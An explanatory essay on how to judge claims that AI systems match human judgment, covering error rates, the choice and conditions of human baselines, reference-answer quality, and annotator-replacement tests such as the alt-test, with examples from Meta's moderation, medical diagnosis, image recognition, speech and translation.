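# What It Means for an AI System to Match Human Judgment

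## What a claim of human parity says

A claim of human parity is a claim that an AI system does some task as well as people do. Researchers have made such claims about labelling photographs, transcribing phone calls and translating the news, usually after a system scored about as well as people on a test. Companies now base staffing decisions on similar claims. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that AI systems would take over more of its content enforcement (finding and removing posts that break its rules) once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. The article adds that, for some kinds of content, Meta wants AI to handle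 nine in ten tasks by the end of the year.

In a hypothetical example, a human reviewer and an AI reviewer judge the same 200 messages, which users of a messaging service have reported as alarming. Each reviewer must decide whether each message contains a credible threat of violence. Half of the messages do, and the other half are harmless jokes, song lyrics and quarrels. The human catches 80% of the threats and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless messages. The AI catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%.

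The 200 messages and their correct verdicts form a benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines as a curated set of questions and answers for measuring a model's performance. The correct verdict on a message is its reference answer, and the test scores both reviewers against it. Whoever supplied that answer can be wrong, but assuming for now that every reference answer is right, a yes-or-no judgment can turn out in four ways.

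| Outcome | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit (true positive): flags a threat | 80 | 90 |
| Miss (false negative): passes a threat | 20 | 10 |
| False alarm (false positive): flags a harmless message | 10 | 20 |
| Correct rejection (true negative): passes a harmless message | 90 | 80 |

The usual rates divide some of these counts by different totals. The hit rate, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is hits divided by all threats, which is 80% for the human and 90% for the AI. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all harmless messages, which is 10% for the human and 20% for the AI. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, so 90% for the human and 80% for the AI. Accuracy is all correct verdicts divided by all 200 messages. The human gets 80 + 90 = 170 right and the AI gets 90 + 80 = 170 right, so both score 85%.

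The human and the AI are equally accurate, at 85%, but the human misses twice as many threats as the AI, and the AI flags twice as many harmless messages as the human. Accuracy doesn't show whether the AI is better at telling threats from jokes or just flags messages more readily, how rare threats are among the reports that actually come in, or how much worse it is to miss a threat than to punish a joke. A full comparison would have to consider all three.

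### A decade of claims

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an image classification error of 4.94%, against 5.1% for a human, on a test with 1,000 categories of photograph. An error here means that the right label was not among five guesses. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared a system with professional transcribers by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The system's rate was 5.8% against the transcribers' 5.9% on calls between strangers with a set topic, and 11.0% against 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) claimed parity in news translation based on quality scores from people who read both languages. All three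 teams worked at Microsoft.

Of the claims current in 2026, Meta's is most similar to the example of the invented reviewers. Meta reports that in early tests its AI systems caught twice as much rule-breaking adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower.

### Five blanks

A complete parity claim specifies five things: the system, the humans it is compared with, the cases, the measure, and the margin within which the system does as well as the humans. The reviewers' scores support the claim that "the AI does as well as this human reviewer on these 200 messages, by accuracy, within two percentage points". The same claim about specificity would be false, because the AI scores ten points lower than the human on that measure. On hit rate, the AI scores ten points higher.

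A claim of parity also needs to identify the system precisely. He and colleagues achieved the 4.94% error in image classification by combining the outputs of six neural networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%, which is higher than the human figure.

The choice of humans matters at least as much. A human baseline is the measured performance of a particular group of people on the same cases, under stated conditions, and measuring a different group can reverse the conclusion. Xiong and colleagues had measured transcribers doing their ordinary work. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reported a lower error rate for expert transcribers told to do a high-quality job, and concluded that nobody had yet reached parity on the task. Some recent claims are much more explicit about the humans used for comparison. King and Worthington (2026),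 in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, say that theirs were well-paid experts whose reviews journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. Meta's comparison is less clear. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company says that it tests AI decisions against those of its most experienced reviewers, but it reports its solicitation result against "people" and uses its current methods, which already combine people with software, as the standard for deployment. A system could meet that standard and still do worse than the experienced reviewers.

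A claim of human parity also depends on which cases were tested. Xiong and colleagues found that people made almost twice as many errors on the calls between friends and relatives as on the calls between strangers, and said that no single number could describe human performance. In academic reviewing, King and Worthington cite two recent comparisons with opposite results. On 119 articles at the journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria. Both results can be correct, since the manuscripts, models and measures all differed, but neither shows whether people or AI review better in general.

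The most common problem with the measure is a missing denominator. The AI reviewer's 20 false alarms are 20% of the harmless messages, about 18% of the messages it flags, and 10% of all messages, and a press office could truthfully call any of these its error rate. The gap is much wider in Meta's real figures for one quarter, quoted by Social Media Today. The company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. But more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so as many as one in eight Instagram removals may have been mistakes. Meta's solicitation claim gives no denominator for its 60%. Its "twice as much" isn't a hit rate either, because it doesn't show how much solicitation the people and the AI missed, or whether they searched the same posts. A system that searches more posts will catch more solicitation even if it is no more skilled.

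The lead that He and colleagues reported, 0.16 percentage points, comes to two or three of the 1,500 pictures that the human labelled. Hassan and colleagues required that there be no statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores, a condition that will usually be met in a small enough test even when a real difference exists. The alternative is to decide before the test how far the machine can fall short of humans and still count as "as good as" them. This limit is called a non-inferiority margin.

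Headlines drop most of this. In 2018 the magazine TechRadar ran "Microsoft's new AI translates Chinese-to-English as well as a human translator". This gives the maker and the language pair but leaves out the translator's training, the restriction to news, the measure and the margin. Little has changed since. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) mentions "real doctors", while the article's own summary specifies generalist physicians in a controlled simulation. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) covers the same study. Its headline is only one word longer but includes the kind of case, the doctors' access to reference materials and the scores, 83% against 36%, a gap wide enough that no margin is needed. It still leaves out the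 simulation and the word "generalist", but lack of space clearly does not explain why the UK headline includes less.

### What "match" can mean

Even after someone fills in all five blanks, "The AI matches human judgment" can still mean that it is right as often as people are, that it is right and wrong on the same cases as people, or that it reaches its answers the way people do. A system can easily do one of these without doing all three.

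The two reviewers make 30 mistakes each. The human misses 20 threats and raises 10 false alarms, while the AI misses 10 threats and raises 20 false alarms. They can share at most 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and they may share no mistakes at all. So although their accuracy is identical, they disagree on at least 20 of the 200 messages, and possibly on as many as 60.

In image classification, Kaiming He and colleagues noted that their system could name the species of a bird or the breed of a dog where most people could say only "bird" or "dog". Yet it failed on pictures that people find easy, especially where the answer depends on context (its error rate for the category "spotlight" was 38%). In speech recognition, Xiong and colleagues found human and machine errors largely equivalent, apart from hesitations such as "um" and acknowledgments such as "uh-huh". But they compared kinds of error,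 and two transcribers can both tend to drop small words without ever dropping the same one.

The remaining sense concerns how a judge reaches its answer. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2024) describes an AI system that learned to identify malignant skin cancers in photographs. One of its important cues was the presence of a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Such a system could consistently agree with a dermatologist without relying on the features a dermatologist looks at.

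The tests described here measure how often a judge is right and on which cases. Because they use only the judge's answers, they cannot show that a system reasons as people do. They can sometimes reveal that a system doesn't. For example, a classifier that relies on rulers should do badly on photographs without them. In the invented case, an AI that flags any mention of a gun might do well on the 200 messages and then miss a threat that mentions no weapon.

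### Whether to keep the phrase

Poibeau (2022) argues in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation* that the term "human parity" misleads even when the study behind it is careful. Poibeau accepts that researchers state their conditions, but the conditions disappear from the titles of their papers and then from the press (Poibeau's example is the TechRadar headline), and the public concludes that machines have solved translation. The word "parity" also suggests that person and machine are doing the same thing. Human translators connect a text to what they know of the world and adapt it to its readers. The systems of the time mostly worked sentence by sentence, produced very literal translations, and often had to guess the gender of a pronoun. Translation also has no winner, unlike the board game Go, and no single correct result.

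Poibeau also complains that talk of parity presents people as replaceable and hides the work they still do. When a team used machine translation to put a textbook on deep learning into French, press coverage focused on the twelve hours the computer took. People had spent about three months on preparation, including compiling a dictionary of 200 technical terms by hand, and they spent ten weeks afterwards revising the translation.

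Today's language models read whole documents, so the pronoun problem is now a poor guide to what they can do. The point about single correct results is weaker for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message is a credible threat, although the people who supply the reference answers may well disagree about borderline messages.

It is still fair to complain that conditions get lost between paper and headline, but the complaint counts much more against the bare phrase "human parity" than against a claim that states its conditions. In *Is AI at human parity yet?*, Beaver (2022) writes that a speech recognition system that meets or exceeds the human score has reached human parity "(in the tested corpus)". Hassan and colleagues went further and defined the term twice. Informally, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human's. For testing,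 they used a statistical definition, under which parity means no significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations. They added that parity does not mean freedom from error and does not automatically extend to other subjects or language pairs.

A definition like that is useful because other people can show the claim to be false. The speech claim drew a direct rebuttal within months because it included a figure for human transcribers, which another team could check by measuring some. They couldn't have tested "our system transcribes very well" in the same way. Poibeau also grants that comparing people with machines is legitimate up to a point. Anyone choosing between a human reviewer and an AI one has to compare them somehow.

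The worry about replacement is harder to answer with better wording. Even a complete parity claim only compares two performances on a test, and the decision whether to remove the person also depends on other things. Meta reports favourable figures but still relies on people to make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and to inform the police.

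## Choosing the humans and the conditions they work under

The human reviewer in the invented example scored 85%, but the example doesn't yet specify that person's training, deadline or colleagues. A student who earns a few cents per verdict, a moderator with three years on the threats team and a forensic psychologist would probably get three different scores on the same 200 messages. The AI, at 85%, might score higher than the student, the same as the moderator and lower than the psychologist. The useful baseline depends on the decision at stake, because there is no single true human baseline. A good way to find it is to ask who would judge the messages, and how, if the AI didn't.

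### Who they are

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee, are cheap and plentiful, so researchers can test many of them. They suit claims about abilities that most adults share, such as seeing what is in a photograph. For a staffing decision, it is better to compare the system with the trained staff whose work it would take over. However, their score also reflects how well their employer trains and equips them, so the same AI will reach parity sooner at a company with rushed, badly briefed reviewers than at a careful one. Specialists are the right comparison where they already handle the hard cases, or where a mistake costs enough that the company would pay for a specialist.

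A parity claim depends as much on the people who grade the translations as on the people the system is compared with. Hassan and colleagues based their 2018 parity claim for news translation on scores that bilingual crowd workers gave to single sentences. Later that year, two other teams had professional translators judge the same system's output. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk found that on isolated sentences the professionals had no clear preference about which version kept the meaning better, but on whole articles they preferred the human one. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues found that professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-professionals did. Toral's team also noticed that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier for the machine.

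Medicine is a harder case because doctors divide the work among themselves. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft, tests doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each participant reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests through a "gatekeeper", a language model that holds the case file, and then commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next. It diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly in one economical setting and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The 21 practising physicians who took part averaged 19.9%.

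All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist would often refer such patients to a specialist, and they ask whether the fair comparison is with a single doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The answer depends on who would use the system. For a remote clinic with no specialist nearby, the generalist is the right baseline and the result is impressive. A teaching hospital that wants to know whether the system could replace its case conferences needs a team's score, which the study doesn't include.

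Someone who claims that a system beats every human has to find the best individual, and the top scorer in a small test is partly lucky. Microsoft's 21 doctors diagnosed an average of about 36 cases each, and the best of them got 41% right. If every doctor had a true accuracy of 20%, chance alone would have spread their scores with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 36), or about 7 percentage points, and the best would typically have scored around 33%. So the 41% probably reflects some real skill, but the same doctor would probably score lower on new cases.

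Panels raise the bar in a way that is easy to underestimate. Suppose three message reviewers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is then right with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or about 94%. Real reviewers tend to stumble over the same messages, so the real gain is smaller. Still, if the service already puts every reported threat before three people, an AI that matches each of them may fall well short of the three together. (A panel can also supply the reference answers, but that is a separate job.)

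### How many

The best-known human score in image recognition, the 5.1% error that He and colleagues' system beat, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes two people who labelled test pictures. The first practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 and had an error of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Researchers adopted the first figure as human performance. If they had used the second, systems would have matched humans earlier, and He and colleagues' system would have beaten the human score by a wide margin. Two people are too few to show how much of the gap between them came from talent and how much from extra practice.

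Giving the first person more pictures would have measured that person's error rate more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown how much other people's error rates differ from it. Suppose that reviewers' true accuracies vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An estimate of that average from *n* randomly chosen reviewers then has a standard error of 5/√*n* points, which is 5 points with one reviewer, 2.5 with four and 1 with twenty-five, however many messages each of them judges. Testing one reviewer can therefore support the claim that the AI does as well as that reviewer within two points, but not the claim that it does as well as the company's reviewers in general.

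### Time, practice and pay

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how far the conditions alone can move a human baseline. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks and cut each to two possible answers. They varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question before or after it. These are the accuracies of the 100 people who took part online:

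| | Question after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as the viewer liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the people who got a glimpse before learning the question, but only 6 beat the people who knew the question and took their time. Both comparisons used the same models and questions.

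Kang and colleagues recommend the unhurried, question-first condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take these tests, but they warn against treating it as the limit of human ability. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large images. Its makers reported human accuracy of 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best on questions where guessing gives 50%. The comparison is rough because the published score covers the full benchmark with its original answer options. Still, the display is a likely cause of the lower score, since the pictures appeared at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants could not zoom in. For questions like these, Kang and colleagues advise researchers to let people zoom or to label the human score as limited by the display.

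When a test is meant to inform a decision about deployment, people should be tested under the conditions they work in. If the messaging service gives its reviewers 30 seconds per message, a test at 30 seconds measures the performance the AI would replace. Even if the AI does better on that test, it may not be the better judge, since the same people might do much better with five minutes. The speech recognition dispute was about much the same difference, between transcribers doing their ordinary work and experts told to take particular care.

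Practice matters most where the task has arbitrary rules. A newcomer has to learn a company's definition of a credible threat, and early mistakes reflect the instructions more than the person's judgment. Developers have usually tuned an AI system's instructions over many trials, so it seems fair to give people some practice cases with feedback before scoring starts.

A bonus for correct verdicts is better than a flat fee per verdict for finding out what people can do, because it rewards care rather than speed. But it may produce better work than an employer would see on a normal shift. Online studies also need a way to spot people who click through without paying attention. Kang and colleagues built eight attention checks into their study. Of the 100 online participants, 84 passed them all, and the others they kept failed one or two.

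### Closed books

The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 preprint could take as long as they liked, and spent about 12 minutes per case. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", so they barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They were concerned that a search might turn up the answer, since the cases are available online, and that the AI-written summaries some search engines now add would make the test partly a comparison of AI with AI.

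These are good reasons for the ban, but it restricts only the doctors. A language model can still draw on the large amount of medical writing it learned from in training. Doctors with a puzzling patient look things up and ask colleagues, so a closed-book score measures them under conditions they rarely work in.

The AI's 83% and the doctors' 36% in the headline quoted earlier come from the version of the study published in Science in October 2026. The doctors in that main result could use textbooks and the internet, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, which carried a Reuters report. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that generalists without these aids got 22%, close to the preprint's 19.9%. Access to the aids therefore cut the AI's advantage from almost four times the doctors'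 accuracy to a little over twice.

The AI still easily outperforms generalists in the fairer test, but the choice of doctors remains an issue. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch objected that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or to several doctors working together.

### What researchers write down

Most benchmark papers contain no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts code 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. The reviewers recorded a human baseline in 146 of 451 coded entries, or 32.4%. Only 16% of the papers used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare results. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on picture-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without stating how many people had produced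 it, and only one report mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that nobody can now reconstruct the human tests with missing details, though this doesn't prove the tests were careless. A benchmark used only to rank models against each other doesn't need a human baseline, but a claim that a model is "superhuman" does.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They condensed the recommendations into a checklist, used it to review 115 existing baselines, and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Wei, name some of the faults in those baselines in *From Human-Level AI Tales to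 AI Leveling Human Scales*: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

Microsoft's preprint has a mild mismatch in test items. Its main chart compares the doctors' results on 56 cases with the AI systems' results on all 304. This probably didn't put the doctors at a disadvantage, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the whole set. A separate chart shows the AI systems' results on the 56 alone.

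*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how AI developers report their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Developers without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another point of reference, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models.

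A usable entry for the invented reviewers might read: "Twenty-five staff moderators, drawn at random from those with at least a year on the threats team, each judged all 200 messages on a normal paid shift, at their own pace, with the written policy and the sender's previous ten messages on screen. The AI had the same policy and messages." A reader could repeat the test from these two sentences.

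### One number or the whole spread

Suppose that five moderators score 93%, 90%, 88%, 80% and 74%. Their average is 85%, so the AI matches the average moderator, although three of the five beat it. If the service hands out messages at random and in equal shares, the average is the figure it needs, because it predicts how many messages the team as a whole gets right. If it wants to know whose work the AI could improve on, it needs the five separate scores. (Averages of hit rates and false-alarm rates bring a further complication when some moderators flag much more readily than others.)

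A percentile scale reports where a system falls within the spread of human scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving AI systems and people the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. The people would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The result for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, would be the percentage of people the system outperforms. The proposal treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching people across all ten faculties.

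The proposal assumes that AI systems should be compared with educated adults in general. That is reasonable for its purpose of tracking broad progress, but much less useful for judging whether a system can do a particular job. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so a system could reach the 99th percentile on medical questions and still do worse than every doctor in the sample. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that anyone deploying a system also has to test it on the actual work.

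Percentiles on separate faculties are also easy to misread when combined. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken singly. If the ten were unrelated, a system just above every median would beat only about one person in a thousand (½ to the tenth power) on all ten at once. That share would approach a half only if the same people were strong at everything. Human abilities do tend to go together, so the actual share is somewhere between the two, but the percentiles alone aren't enough to calculate it.

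Romero and colleagues propose a scale that grades questions by how few people would answer them correctly. If a share *p* of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is −log₁₀(*p*). A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. A coded threat that 3% of people would recognise is at about level 1.5. The scale is more useful than percentiles at the top of the range, where moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th looks small even though only a tenth as many people remain ahead.

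Nobody has tested the world's population, so the scale relies on estimates from language models. Romero and colleagues took published results from school tests and reasoning puzzles, described the test-takers to a model, and had it estimate how humanity as a whole would have done, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. They checked the method by giving models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking for the rate among everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the subgroup's rate held for everyone. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and they correlated less well with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted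 rates did (about 0.83).

The levels also have to mean the same thing for different abilities. In the earlier scheme that Romero and colleagues started from, a language model uses a written rubric to assign each question a level, on the assumption that each step up makes success ten times rarer. When they compared those levels with their population estimates, a step up made success about 32 times rarer for questions made difficult by the volume of material, about 5 times rarer for knowledge, and hardly rarer at all for comprehension. They recommend recalibrating each scale before comparing a system's levels across abilities. The recalibration relies on the language models' estimates for humanity, which the subgroup checks can't confirm because they only extrapolate from some of a test's takers to all of them.

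## Settling what counts as the right answer

The two message reviewers' scores of 85% are accurate only if every reference answer is right. Someone had to decide which of the 200 messages contain a credible threat, and that person can make the same mistakes as the reviewers. The less the reference answers depend on the kind of people being tested, the more the test can show about those people. If moderators supply the answers and other moderators take the test, any mistake that moderators commonly make will count as correct.

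### From outcomes to votes

Using later events to settle the right answer depends least on anyone's opinion. If a sender turned up at the victim's door with a knife, the message was a threat, whatever the reviewers thought of it. But an outcome may measure something slightly different from what the reviewers were asked to judge. A sender can mean a threat and then calm down, or give up after a visit from the police. If the test counts a message as a threat only when an attack follows, a report that led to that visit is scored as a false alarm.

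Outcomes can also be missing for the cases in dispute, and bail is the standard example. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on what the defendant would probably do if released. Only released defendants can miss their court date, so the jailed defendants have no outcome to check. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the 60 who came to the hearing with family and jails the other 40. If 6 of the 60 miss court, an algorithm that has only the records will put the risk at 10% for all 100 and recommend releasing the 40 as well. The true risk for those 40 might be 30%, and more data on released defendants would not reveal it.

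Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around this using records from New York City. Chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers had an algorithm pick people to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, until its jailing rate equalled that of stricter judges. They knew how everyone in this pool had behaved, so they could compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judges', and they found that the algorithm's were better.

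That comparison works only when the algorithm jails more people than the lenient judges did. To test the algorithm on all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what the jailed ones would have done if released, using released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime (measured mainly as failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are the study's best known, but they are less reliable than the comparison with stricter judges because they depend more on the records capturing what the judges saw.

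A messaging service has the same gap in its data if it follows up only on the messages that its reviewers flag. It rarely learns about threats the reviewers missed, so an AI that misses the same threats looks accurate.

When there is no outcome to check against, a more thorough examination of the same case can be used instead. A dermatologist can only make an informed guess from a photograph of a growth, but a biopsy shows whether it is malignant. For a message, an investigator could read the sender's whole history and interview both the sender and the recipient. The extra information makes the answer fairly independent of the reviewers. However, the selection problem returns, because dermatologists mostly biopsy growths that look suspicious, so a cancer that looks harmless may still be labeled harmless.

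An expert panel usually has the same information as the people in the test and is supposed to judge it better. If the experts learned from the same manual as the reviewers, they will share any mistakes in it, and adding more experts won't correct them. Discussion can also let the most senior member decide, and a single final verdict hides a three-to-two split. Some benchmark builders drop the split cases, which makes the test easier than the real work.

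A majority vote among ordinary reviewers is the least independent source, especially if the voters also provide the human baseline. In the earlier panel, three moderators are each right on 85% of messages, and their majority is right on about 94% if their mistakes are unrelated. A fourth moderator of the same skill matches the majority on about 81% of messages, but each voter matches it on about 87% because their own vote helped form it. Testing the voters against their own majority would therefore give them an advantage of more than six percentage points over an equally skilled AI that had no vote.

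### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong, which is 10 of the 200 messages. A perfect judge disagrees with all ten wrong answers and scores 95%. A system that copies the labellers' verdicts, including their mistakes, scores 100%. The damage is worse when an imperfect human competes with an AI that has picked up the labellers' habits:

| Judge | Truly right | Score on the test |
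|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 200 (100%) | 190 (95%) |
| Copy of the labellers | 190 (95%) | 200 (100%) |
| Human whose mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' | 180 (90%) | 172 (86%) |
| AI that repeats the labellers' ten mistakes and adds 19 of its own | 171 (85.5%) | 181 (90.5%) |

The AI appears to be 4.5 points ahead of the human but is really 4.5 points behind. This could easily happen if the AI was trained on verdicts from the team that labelled the test.

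Wrong labels do less harm if they are unrelated to either judge's mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, a judge with true accuracy *a* then scores *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels. With 5% wrong labels, judges who are truly right 90% and 85% of the time score 86% and 81.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, but the better judge still scores higher.

A very high score can therefore be a sign that the AI is repeating mistakes in the labels. If 10 of the 200 labels are wrong, an AI that matches 196 of them must have repeated at least six of the mistakes. To find these, experts need to recheck messages where the AI and the label agree, as well as those where they disagree, without knowing either verdict. If they recheck only the disagreements, they can only correct labels in the AI's favour.

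### When agreement is the only standard

Some questions have no outcome or better test to check human judgments against, even in principle. Whether a summary reads well or a remark is offensive depends on how people take it. For these questions, researchers ask several annotators (people who label cases) and measure how much they agree.

Raw agreement is a poor measure because people often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for this, is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often annotators use each label. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. If two moderators disagree on 30 of 200 messages (15%) and each flags half of the messages, chance alone would produce about 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.50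 = 0.70. If each flags only a tenth, chance disagreement is about 18% and alpha falls to 0.17, although they still agree on 85% of the messages.

Alpha describes a group, so it doesn't directly show whether an AI could replace one member. Three recent procedures are designed to test that.

### Leaving one annotator out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the AI with each annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the standard. Their procedure, the alt-test, needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases. Suppose three moderators, Ana, Ben and Carl, have judged the same 100 messages.

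The test first leaves out Ana. For each message, it compares the share of the remaining moderators who agree with the AI with the share who agree with Ana. Whichever has the larger share gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Suppose 88 of 100 messages are ties, mostly because the AI and Ana gave the same verdict. On the other 12, Ben and Carl side with the AI three times and with Ana nine times. The AI then has 91 points and Ana has 97, so their estimated "advantage probabilities" are 0.91 and 0.97.

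The test then subtracts an amount ε from the person's figure, because a person is slower and more expensive than a language model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained staff, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Ana is a skilled annotator, so the AI's figure has to exceed 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82 by more than chance would explain. A paired t-test on the 100 messages gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the test counts this as a win for the AI, even though Ana's colleagues sided with her three times as often as with the AI.

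The test then repeats this for Ben and for Carl. Three comparisons give the AI three chances to win by luck, and the comparisons overlap because each moderator helps to judge the other two. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of wins that are false to at most 5% even when the tests depend on each other. With three moderators, a single win requires a p-value below about 0.009, while for three wins every p-value must be below about 0.027.

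Finally, the winning rate is the share of annotators that the AI beats. The AI passes if this rate is 0.5 or more. An AI that beats two of the three moderators has a winning rate of 0.67, so it passes.

The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. If Ana had been a crowd worker, with an allowance of 0.1, the same verdicts would have given a p-value of about 0.12 and no win. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and all four failed on every dataset but one when it was below 0.05. The suggested values also allow the largest shortfall against experts, whom an employer may have hired because mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, including by the seriousness of mistakes, so a service that screens for violence could reasonably choose a much smaller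 one.

They tried the test on ten datasets with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given plain instructions, the models passed in 25 of 56 pairings of model and dataset. On eight of the ten datasets, at least one model passed. When the instructions included four worked examples, two models also passed on a ninth dataset, which asks for ratings of summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations.

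The overall verdicts don't show differences within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed the questions about colour but struggled with those about asymmetry and irregular borders. In the summary ratings, experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the source text. Mistral's small model passed this question because it also gave most summaries the top mark, while the other models did so only about 30% of the time. Yet across the whole dataset, Mistral's marks had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. An AI can do well by learning the usual answer, even if it isn't much good at spotting exceptions.

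### Mixing the AI into a panel

The alt-test needs the same people to label many of the same cases, but much real annotation isn't organised that way. Crowd workers may label a few items and leave, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-authored the alt-test, propose a version that needs only several human labels per case, no matter who gave them.

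In each of many rounds, AltRA-Test draws a random sample of cases, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels per case to form a human panel. It then replaces one randomly chosen label per case with the AI's label to form a mixed panel. The test computes Krippendorff's alpha for both panels and subtracts the human panel's value from the mixed panel's. A positive difference means the AI's labels made the panel more consistent.

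The test allows a small drop in alpha, which is larger when people disagree more. With panels of three, the default margin is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), so the AI may add at most 10% to the existing disagreement. If the moderators' alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. If their alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. The margin shrinks for larger panels, because one label out of ten affects alpha less than one out of three. The AI passes if the difference plus the margin is above zero at the fifth percentile of the rounds, or in about 95% of them.

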